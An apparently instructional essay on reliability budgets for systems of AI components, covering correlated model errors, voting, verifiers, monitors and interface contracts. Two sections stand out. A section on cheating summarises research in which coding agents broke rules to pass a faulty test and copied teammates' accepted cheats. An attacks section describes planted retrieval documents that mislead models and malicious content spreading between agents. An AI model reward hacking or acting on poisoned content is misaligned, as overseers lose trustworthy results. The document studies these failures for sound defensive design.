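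In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the angle between three points on a straight line can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these.

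In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent software didn't reliably help. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

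Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single programs' failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so voting helped mainly by outvoting one very bad program. It didn't help when two of the three programs had the same fault.

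### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the two models have in common.

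The 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. This agreement matters for voting because wrong answers can win a vote only if they agree. It also matters when one model judges other models' work, because the judge will tend to accept mistakes it shares. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, if one wrong option is especially tempting.

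*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judge models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

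These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best model required an answer key. An integrator without graded requests might pick a worse model. But an integrator who has them should compare the vote with the best model, since the average model is much easier to beat.

Repeated answers from one model add even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. If the errors of *N* answers have an average correlation of $\rho$, the answers are worth only

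$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them were worth about 1.1. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which made thirty worth about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, because its answers to any one question varied around the same wrong value.

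It is less clear how much diversity helps. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams built from one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that using a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at a mathematics problem didn't help. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in committees of different models were correlated weakly enough for voting to work. The fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently, so the integrator has to count joint failures on the system's own requests.

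### The common-cause fraction

Safety engineers often describe dependence between redundant parts with a single number, the common-cause fraction or beta factor. It is the share of a component's failures in which the whole group fails at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta-factor model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508.

Suppose each of two retrievers fails on 4% of requests and the common-cause fraction is 10%. Shared causes then make both fail on 0.4% of requests, and their remaining failures coincide by chance on about 0.13%, for a total of 0.53%. Adding a third retriever would lower the rate at which all of them fail to about 0.405%, and adding more copies could not bring it below 0.4%. If the failures were independent, three retrievers would all fail on only 0.0064% of requests. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives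 a similar floor for votes among AI agents.

An integrator can estimate the common-cause fraction by running both retrievers on the same requests. If each misses 20 of 500 requests and five of those misses are shared, the common-cause fraction is about 23%. Independent failures would produce an average of 0.8 shared misses. The estimate includes joint failures on hard requests as well as those with a real shared cause, so it can change with the operational profile. With only five joint failures, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the joint failure rate is about 2.1%, so the integrator shouldn't yet claim a rate close to the 0.16% expected under independence.

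### Three models and nine substances

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this model to a system that looks up official hazard statements for chemicals, such as warnings about toxicity. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard statement codes. The researchers replaced the third agent with three models that vote on each code. To isolate this step, they used saved copies of the pages.

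The researchers chose nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and gave each one to each model ten times. An output counted as correct only if its codes matched the official record exactly. Server errors removed three of the 270 calls. Two substances had one hazard statement and seven had several. The researchers assumed that substances with several statements would make up 80% of real requests.

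They then calculated the voting system's failure probability as

$$P(\text{system fails}) = v + (1-v)\,J,$$

where *v* is the probability that the voting software itself fails and *J* is the probability that at least two of the three models fail. If *v* were 5% and *J* were 4%, the system would fail on 5% + 0.95 × 4% = 8.8% of requests. Adding models can reduce *J*, but the total can never fall below *v*.

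The calculation of *J* attributes a fraction $\gamma$ of the best model's failure probability to a shared cause that makes all three models fail, and treats the remaining failures as independent. The main results use *v* = 0.1% and $\gamma$ = 0. The ranges come from HIP-LLM, the earlier method that repeats an estimate under many prior beliefs.

| | Failures in the test | Estimated failure probability |
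|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05%–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2%–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9%–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6%–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2%–5.0% |

Voting protected the system from its two weaker models but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. In the calculation, most of the vote's failures happen because the two weaker models fail on the same request and outvote the best one. If the component that counts the votes failed on 5% of requests, the system's failure range would rise to 8.3%–10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

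Raising the common-cause fraction $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 moved the upper end of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect is small mostly because of how Tunctürk and colleagues define $\gamma$. The shared part can't exceed the best model's small failure probability, so $\gamma$ can't represent a cause that affects only the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen. On substances with several statements, Gemini fails on at least about 10% of requests and Qwen on at least about 42%, by the lower estimates. They would fail together on about 4.3% of requests if their failures were independent, but on 10% if every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure.

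In the test, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independence predicted about three such runs. This is weak evidence against independence, because the failures were clustered by substance. All seven Gemini failures were on one substance, and all thirty Qwen failures were on three others. If Gemini fails on one of seven substances and Qwen fails on three, each picked at random, there is a 4/7 chance that they have no substance in common.

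Repeating nine substances ten times provides much less evidence than 90 different requests would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4%–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote to 4.8%–40.7%. These ranges overlap too much to tell from this test which is safer. The substances also weren't a random sample, and the models may have learned the substances' hazard codes in training.

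The vote's only failure came from a part of the system that the formula leaves out. A server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone, so the system fell back on requiring the other two models to agree. One of them omitted a code, so the system dropped it. If Gemini had answered, it and the remaining model could have outvoted the omission. An integrator who allocates part of the error budget to a voting system therefore needs to test it with one model missing and estimate how often that happens.

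All three models also read the same page with the same prompt. If the first agent had found the wrong page, all three could have agreed on the wrong codes. A second route to the evidence may help more than a fourth model reading the same page. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Agents in a flat network still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could reach them another way, while those in a sequence or hierarchy completed about 3%.

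### The worst case over all correlations

The common-cause fraction requires an estimate that integrators often don't have. The Google-led method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculates the highest risk that any pattern of correlation could produce. It works as a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they happen:

1. An engineer tests each tool on cases with known answers and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to set an upper bound on its failure rate. Classifiers supply a range for the probability that each file contains sensitive data.
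2. The monitor builds a graph of how each fact follows from earlier ones. For example, a merged file is sensitive if either source was, and a redacted file is sensitive if the source was and the redaction failed.
3. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor calculates the highest probability of a leak that is consistent with the graph and all the bounds. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

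In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to a vendor. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time. The redacted file has at most a 10% chance of still being sensitive, which occurs if redaction fails only on sensitive files. Adding the second file's 20% gives a worst-case chance of 30% that the merged file is sensitive. The chance is 27.2% under independence and 20% with the most favourable correlations.

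An exact calculation has to cover every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. The monitor therefore tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This approximation can overstate the worst case but never understates it. On two collections of agent tasks, the approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

In tests on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 runs by agents with tools, the monitor blocked every unsafe action with a 20% limit. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of the unsafe actions in the shell commands and 88% in the agent runs.

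These results are weaker evidence about real leaks than they seem. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, so a method that assumes independence was bound to miss some. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also generated the input probabilities at random and left out the most complex tasks. Much of the gap arose because the simulation drew each probability from anywhere in its range. When it used the upper bounds instead, it caught 96% of the unsafe shell sequences.

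The approximation itself caused few unnecessary blocks, since at least 98% of the monitor's blocks on these tasks were justified by the exact worst case. Guarding against every possible correlation can cause many more. In one test, the researchers specified that all the input files were positively correlated, which lowers the true worst case. With a 20% limit, this lower worst case justified only 61% of the blocks by the independence-based simulation. A worst-case monitor that wasn't told about the positive correlation would have blocked at least as many safe actions, because its estimate is never lower than the one that assumes independence. The new monitor was told, and 98% of its blocks were justified.

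The worst-case bound can also overstate the risk by more as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100%. The actual chance could be as low as 2%, and it would be 64% if the files were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can rise towards 100% in long runs even when every starting probability is small.

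In the worst case, adding a redundant component does not lower the failure rate. Two retrievers that each fail on 4% of requests could fail on the same requests, so the pair would still need an allocation of 4%. The integrator can allocate less only with evidence of how often they fail together, such as a count of joint failures.

### Attackers as a common cause

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. If they can, failure rates measured on ordinary requests no longer apply, because an attacker chooses inputs that make a component fail.

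*ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks that plant a single document for each target question. The document has to rank high enough for the retriever to return it, and it has to mislead the language model that reads it. In the maintenance assistant, the retriever could return a false manual page that then misleads the planner. If the verifier checked work orders against the same manuals, the page would probably mislead it too. The three components' ordinary error rates of 4%, 3% and 10% wouldn't predict how often this attack succeeds.

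Suppose 3% of the technicians' requests concern one type of pump, and the false page makes all of those orders wrong. Those errors alone exceed the 2% budget, yet a retriever team that kept testing on its old questions and documents would still report 4%. Conformal guarantees would also fail, because the new requests would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration requests.

The effect can also spread beyond the component that first reads the document. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which malicious content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. They also note that CaMeL, a defence against hidden instructions, gives each agent a guarantee that doesn't carry over when one agent calls another as a tool.

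An integrator can measure how often test attacks succeed, but has no stable rate for how often real attackers will try. A separate limit on successful attacks therefore makes more sense than counting them against the 2% budget. If 100 test attacks all fail, that supports a 3% upper bound on the success rate only for attacks of the same kind, and a real attacker can switch to another. A barrier that doesn't depend on the documents is more convincing. For example, the system could reject any torque setting above a maximum stored in a database that neither the agents nor the people who write the documents can edit.

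### Cheating that spreads between agents

A component can also be a common cause of failure for the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents in a team saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

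In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. All the tasks were programming problems.

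If the maintenance assistant's planner could read earlier work orders, one accepted shortcut might similarly affect many later orders. The planner team wouldn't catch this if each of its tests started with an empty record. The integrator would have to repeat the tests with realistic records, including some that contain accepted mistakes.

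## How much error can a verifier remove?

The verifier in the invented maintenance assistant catches 90% of planted errors. If it catches real errors at the same rate, it cuts wrong work orders from 7.1% of requests to 0.71%, well within the 2% budget. If it catches only 60% of the errors that the other components really make, 7.1% × 40% = 2.84% of requests end in a wrong order, which is over budget even though no component has changed.

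### Two error rates and four responses

A verifier's miss rate, *m*, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does next.

| Response to a rejected order | Effect on the error budget |
|---|---|
| Block it | Adds no wrong orders, but some requests get no order |
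| Correct it | Repairs some wrong orders and may spoil good ones |
| Retry | Gives the system another chance to be right, and another to be wrong and accepted |
| Escalate it to a person | Takes time and adds the person's own mistakes |

A system can adjust its checks to the risk of each action. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) surveys agent designs in which a read-only query may run with little checking, while a payment or another irreversible action triggers further checks or needs a person's confirmation. The system in *Relational Deep Dive* (2025), which turns documents into database tables, instead weighs accuracy against the cost of human corrections.

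With *m* = 40% and *r* = 5%, the assistant's verifier rejects 8.9% of all orders, and slightly more than half of those are good. Out of 10,000 requests, technicians would have to review about 890, which would take 74 hours at five minutes each. If they got 5% of those wrong, they would add about 0.45 percentage points to the system's error rate. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes how auditing machine output all day wears engineers down, so the technicians' error rate may rise above 5%.

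### The share of errors among accepted orders

Let *e* be the error rate before checking. A share *em* of all requests ends in an accepted wrong order, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) ends in an accepted good one. The share of errors among accepted orders is therefore

$$\frac{em}{em + (1-e)(1-r)} = \frac{0.0284}{0.0284 + 0.8826} \approx 3.1\%.$$

The formula is easier to use as odds, the ratio of wrong orders to good ones:

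$$\text{odds after checking} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{m}{1-r}.$$

The assistant's verifier accepts 40% of wrong orders and 95% of good ones, so it multiplies the odds of an error among accepted orders by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A verifier that accepts wrong and good orders equally often multiplies the odds by 1. However strict it is, it rejects orders without lowering the error rate among those it accepts.

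Blocking orders raises accuracy among the accepted ones from 92.9% to 96.9%. But the share of requests that end in a good order falls from 92.9% to 88.3%, because the verifier blocks some good orders and can't create new ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* found a similar difference in a benchmark of six reliability layers, which are checks applied to a language model's output. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy by fixing them. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the share of records that come out usable, rather than accuracy alone. It also found that the initial extraction step limited the whole pipeline's yield, so builders should improve that step before adding more checks.

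### Retrying until something passes

Retrying recovers much of the lost yield. If every attempt has the same error rates and the attempts are independent, the verifier accepts each one with probability *s* = *em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). After up to *N* attempts, the share of requests that end in a wrong order is

$$\frac{em}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As *N* grows, this approaches *em*/*s*, the same 3.1% as before. Retrying raises the share of good orders from 88.3% to 96.9%, but also raises the share of wrong ones from 2.84% to 3.1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the matching result for correct answers and calls their limit the "precision ceiling". More attempts can bring a system closer to that ceiling, but raising it requires a better generator or verifier.

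Retrying is riskier than this calculation suggests because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of routine requests and 53% of hard ones wrong, and one request in ten is hard. The average error rate is still 7.1%.

| Attempts allowed | Good orders | Wrong orders | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88.3% | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| Two | 94.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Unlimited | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0% |

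Among orders accepted at the first attempt, 3.1% are wrong. That rises to 10% at the second attempt and 25% after that, because the verifier accepts most routine orders immediately and the hard requests remain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts regraded answers that a verifier had accepted and found a higher share of wrong answers on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models that regraded the answers underestimated that share.

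Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, calculated how many attempts to allow when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's own tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which accepted programs were wrong. A correct program earned one point, and the penalty for a wrong one was set between zero and eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with free computation. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

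The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. Both models are outdated, so the limit of five attempts shouldn't be copied. The ceiling still applies to newer models because it follows from the arithmetic, as long as the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

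Requests that the system can never answer correctly are the worst case, because every acceptance is an error. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, such a request has a 56% chance of ending in a wrong answer within 16 attempts. In simulations from *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), a verifier with this 5% rate accepted wrong answers to most of the hopeless problems, which removed them from the queue. Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among problems and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. When the model fails on most problems, this is wasteful even without a verifier, because one more attempt helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty.

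An integrator can use rejections to spot hard requests. In the example, 10% of all requests are hard, but the share rises to 38% among requests whose first order the verifier rejected. Sending a request to a technician after one or two rejections focuses human time on the requests the system handles worst.

### How well do model judges work?

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so it multiplied the odds of an error by about 0.54. In the maintenance assistant, a judge with those rates would let wrong orders through on 3.6% of requests. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, an old model, and current judges are probably better.

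Asking more judges didn't help on that set. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote usually accepted them too. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did. Voting improves the accepted answers only if it lowers the ratio *m*/(1 − *r*), which has to be measured for each task.

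A stricter rule rejects an output if any check objects. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that this rule kept improving error detection in proofs as checks were added, while majority voting barely changed it. A single check often overlooks a proof's flaw, so a majority can outvote the one check that found it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nemotron models to write olympiad proofs, accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two models, approved it. In an audit of 300 proofs, this panel accepted about 1% of the incorrect ones. Requiring only 14 approvals raised that share to 17% and let in one incorrect proof for each additional correct one. An independent jury did not give full marks to two of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted unanimously.

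If three checks of the assistant's orders each missed 40% of errors independently, all three would miss only 6.4%, and 0.45% of requests would end in a wrong order. But false rejections would rise from 5% to 14%, and the checks would reject a fifth of all orders. If the checks missed the same errors, much of the increase in false rejections would remain, but the extra checks would remove few or no additional errors.

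A strict verifier can also fail outright when most outputs are wrong. Bae tested reward models, which are trained to score answers, on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. The acceptance threshold let through only 1% of wrong answers, and Llama had an average of two attempts per problem.

| Problems | Reward model | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share of accepted |
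|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 3.5% | 1.5% | 30% |
| MATH500 | InternLM2 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 81% |
| GPQA | ArmorRM | 0.5% | 1.6% | 76% |
| GPQA | Qwen | 0.3% | 2.1% | 88% |

At this threshold, the reward models accepted only 2% to 15% of the correct answers. Since at least 87% of all answers were wrong, accepting even 1% of the wrong ones was enough for them to rival or outnumber the accepted correct ones. On GPQA, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing. A small model's hardest problems are an extreme test, but a verifier's average error rates could hide a similar failure on the assistant's unusual requests.

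A filter can also do more harm than good when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that fixes software issues, filtering a single attempt through a model judge cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes. That measure treats a rejected fix and a wrong one as equally bad, so an integrator whose wrong orders do real damage might still prefer the filter.

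Changing the generator changes the verifier's miss rate. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, which is partly what the formula predicts for a higher *e*. But stronger models' wrong programs are harder to catch. Iyengar reports that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Suppose a better planner and retriever halve the assistant's *e* to 3.55%, but the remaining errors are subtler and *m* rises from 40% to 60%. Wrong orders then fall only from 2.84% to 2.13% of requests, which is still over budget.

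### What deterministic checks can and cannot catch

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same verdict every time. The strongest example is a proof checker, which accepts only correct proofs. Stroebl and colleagues note that a system can therefore safely keep trying until a proof passes. Most other deterministic checks accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss edge cases, and that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers.

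A fixed rule also checks only what it was written to check. A schema check on a work order can confirm that the torque field contains a number, but not that the number is for the right pump. Microsoft's (2026) guide to analysing old software lists what each check proves. A script can confirm that everything the output mentions exists in the code. An AI check covers whether the output follows the documentation standards. A domain expert has to confirm the business rules, and that confirmation covers only the part the expert reviews.

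Removing the chance to make an error is better than checking for it. In another system from Microsoft (2026), ordinary code copies fields such as an event's severity from the source, and a test confirms that every copy matches. The model decides only questions that need judgement, such as which section a record belongs in. In InfoQ's benchmark, deterministic checks beat paid models, and InfoQ also recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible. The maintenance assistant could copy part numbers from the database instead of letting the planner write them.

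The benefit of adding a deterministic check to a model judge depends on how many of the same errors both catch. Suppose a third of the assistant's wrong orders break a rule that a program can test. If the judge already catches all of those, 2.84% of requests still end in a wrong order after the check is added. If the judge misses all of them, the check lowers the rate to 0.47%. The integrator can measure this overlap by running both on the same set of real errors.

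### Who should get the credit?

If the verifier had an allocation for its misses alongside the other components' allocations, the integrator would count each wrong order twice: once against the component that made the error and once against the verifier that accepted it. It is simpler to set limits for the other components before verification and multiply each component's errors by the verifier's miss rate for that kind of error:

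| Component | Errors before verification | Share missed | Wrong orders that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 4% | 60% | 2.40% |
| Planner | 3% | 14% | 0.42% |
| Tool wrapper | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Total | 7.1% | 40% | 2.84% |

These invented miss rates differ because a verifier that compares the order with the retrieved passage can easily detect a number the planner copied wrongly, but not a passage about the wrong pump. Halving the retriever's errors would bring the total down to 1.64%, which is within budget, while halving the planner's would bring it down only to 2.63%. The two improvements would look much more alike if we used a single average miss rate of 40% for both components.

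The multiplication is safe only if the miss rates are measured on the system's own errors, because those rates already include any tendency of the verifier to fail on the same requests as the planner. At an error rate of 7.1%, technicians have to grade about 1,400 orders to find 100 real errors. If the verifier missed 40 of them, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate would be about 49%, and the integrator should give it credit for catching only 51%. Planted errors take much less work to obtain and are still useful for finding weak spots, but they don't justify credit by themselves.

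The verifier needs its own allocation for errors it introduces. If it rewrote the 5% of good orders it wrongly rejects and spoiled a tenth of them, it would add 0.46 percentage points to the error rate, almost a quarter of the budget. A verifier that only blocks orders needs a limit on false rejections instead, because otherwise its team could meet any target for misses by rejecting nearly everything.

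Crediting the verifier also gives the other teams a reason to relax. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses the programmer Robert C. Martin, who wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read his agents' code because the tests and other checks around them gave him very high confidence. Martin has since retreated from that setup. Seemann adds that reading code never caught every defect either, so relying on good tests isn't necessarily careless. It becomes dangerous when nobody has measured what the tests miss. If the integrator believed that the verifier caught 90% of errors, the other components could make errors on 20% of requests and still appear to meet the 2% budget. With the real catch rate of 60%, 8% of requests would end in a wrong order.

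Separate limits before verification make this visible, provided the integrator grades some orders before the verifier filters them. The planner team shouldn't substitute the verifier's acceptance rate for that grading. If the team adjusts its prompts to raise that rate, it may remove the errors the verifier catches and keep those it misses, which raises *m*. Stroebl and colleagues warn of a similar effect in training, where a model rewarded by an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

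## What should separate teams agree on before they integrate?

A limit on the planner's errors means little until its team knows what the retriever will send. Engineers who assemble systems from separately built parts settle such questions with assume-guarantee contracts, which record assumptions about each component's input and guarantees about its output. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) presents these contracts as a response to the trouble companies have in combining subsystems from many manufacturers. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes their aim as letting a company subcontract parts and still be sure that they will work together. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives a general mathematical theory of contracts and applies it to the requirements for a parking garage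 and the timing of software in cars.

### Checking that the promises fit

The integrator checks that each assumption is covered by a guarantee. Suppose the retriever team in the maintenance assistant example guarantees that the right passage is among the first 20 results, but the planner reads only the first five. If the passage is in the first 20 for 96% of requests and in the first five for 90%, the planner does not get it on 10% of requests instead of 4%. The integrator can find this mismatch before testing by comparing two documents.

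An AI component meets its guarantee only most of the time, so its contract also needs a failure rate. Let *A* mean that a request meets the retriever's input condition, and *R* that the planner receives the right passage. Then

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) + P(A \text{ holds, } R \text{ fails}) + P(R \text{ holds, order wrong}).$$

The retriever team is responsible for the second term and the planner team for the third, but neither is responsible for the first. If 1% of requests concern a machine whose manual is missing from the index, the total is 1% + 4% + 3% = 8%, although the two teams' figures add to only 7%. The integrator has to make someone responsible for the missing manuals, reject those requests, or cover them from the reserve.

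In contract theory, a new version of a component can replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The stronger retriever from the earlier example would meet that condition even though it led to more incorrect work orders, because its contract didn't cover how misleading the other passages were. Teams can also violate a written contract. The Mars Climate Orbiter's interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software produced pound-force seconds. So the integrator still has to test the assembled system.

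### A sample agreement for the retriever

The agreement below is invented, like the assistant.

| Term | What the retriever team and the integrator agree |
|---|---|
| Unit of failure | One request for which the first five results don't include the right passage |
| Request mix | Last month's requests, of which one in five is unusual; retest if that share passes one in four |
| Input condition | The request names a machine on the plant's list, and the index contains its current manual |
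| Upper bound | Failure on at most 6% of requests, with 95% confidence |
| Test data | 500 requests that the integrator draws at random, technicians grade and the team never sees |
| When uncertain | Return "no passage found" instead of the nearest match, on at most 3% of requests |
| Version | Search software, embedding model, settings for splitting documents, and index date |
| Changes | Ten working days' notice, and a retest by the integrator before the change goes live |

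The 6% limit is the retriever's earlier upper bound of 5.8%, rounded up. A "no passage found" reply sends the request to a technician and doesn't count as a failure. These replies need their own limit because the team could otherwise meet the 6% limit by refusing every difficult question. With a 3% limit on these replies, technicians would receive up to 300 of every 10,000 requests.

The teams could exempt new documents from the notice period and run a short automatic test after each addition. Otherwise, technicians would wait ten working days for each new manual. A new embedding model still needs notice, as the nine-day failure described earlier showed.

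### A tool wrapper's four outcomes

The wrapper's agreement needs the same terms, with failures counted per request instead of per call. It must also list the outcomes that the planner has to distinguish.

| Outcome | What the wrapper returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Record found | "Found", with the data and their date | The planner uses the data |
| No result | "None", meaning that the search worked and no such record exists | The planner notes this in the order |
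| Failed call | "Failed", with the reason | The system retries once, then asks a technician |
| Wrong result | "Found", because the wrapper can't tell | The integrator compares a sample with the plant's own records |

If the database times out and the wrapper returns an empty list, the planner could treat a pump as never serviced and order the wrong work.

The Model Context Protocol does not make all these distinctions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which covers the revision of 28 July 2026, defines two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request is malformed, the tool doesn't exist or the server has failed. A tool execution error, the flagged kind described earlier, covers failed API calls, invalid inputs and broken business rules. An empty result has no status of its own, and a tool can't flag a wrong result that it treats as correct.

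A wrapper team can add the missing status through the tool's output schema, which specifies the form of its results. The schema could require a status field containing "found", "none" or "failed". If a tool has an output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check results against it. Like the earlier check on the torque field, this check would not catch a wrong value in the right form.

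Under the protocol, servers should also notify subscribed clients when the list of available tools changes. But a team that rewrote a database query behind an unchanged tool would have no reason to send that notification, and the standard fields of a tool definition don't include a version number. The agreement therefore has to require teams to announce changes.

Software can enforce some of these terms. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) sets a condition on each tool's inputs, another on its outputs, and rules for the order of calls. For example, before an airline agent cancels a booking, it must check that none of the flights has already departed. The agent writes its plan as a small program, and a verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. A monitor checks each call during the run and blocks violations. If a tool's output breaks its condition, the run stops, because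 the check of the plan relied on that condition.

On 207 tasks with four models, the system broke no rules, while the best compliance rate among the alternatives was 93%. It also completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative. The perfect compliance is largely due to the design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to measure compliance. A missing or mistaken rule would not show up in that figure. They had a language model draft the rules and then checked them by hand. That check matters because, in a benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

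### Parts built before the system is known

The four teams know which assistant they are building for, but a car supplier may develop a part before knowing which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, calls such a part a safety element out of context. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the process in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier assumes safety requirements and a design for the surrounding system, then develops and tests the part on that basis. The integrator later has to establish that those assumptions are true in the actual vehicle. The part comes with a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as a description of the constraints on using the part and the work required to integrate it.

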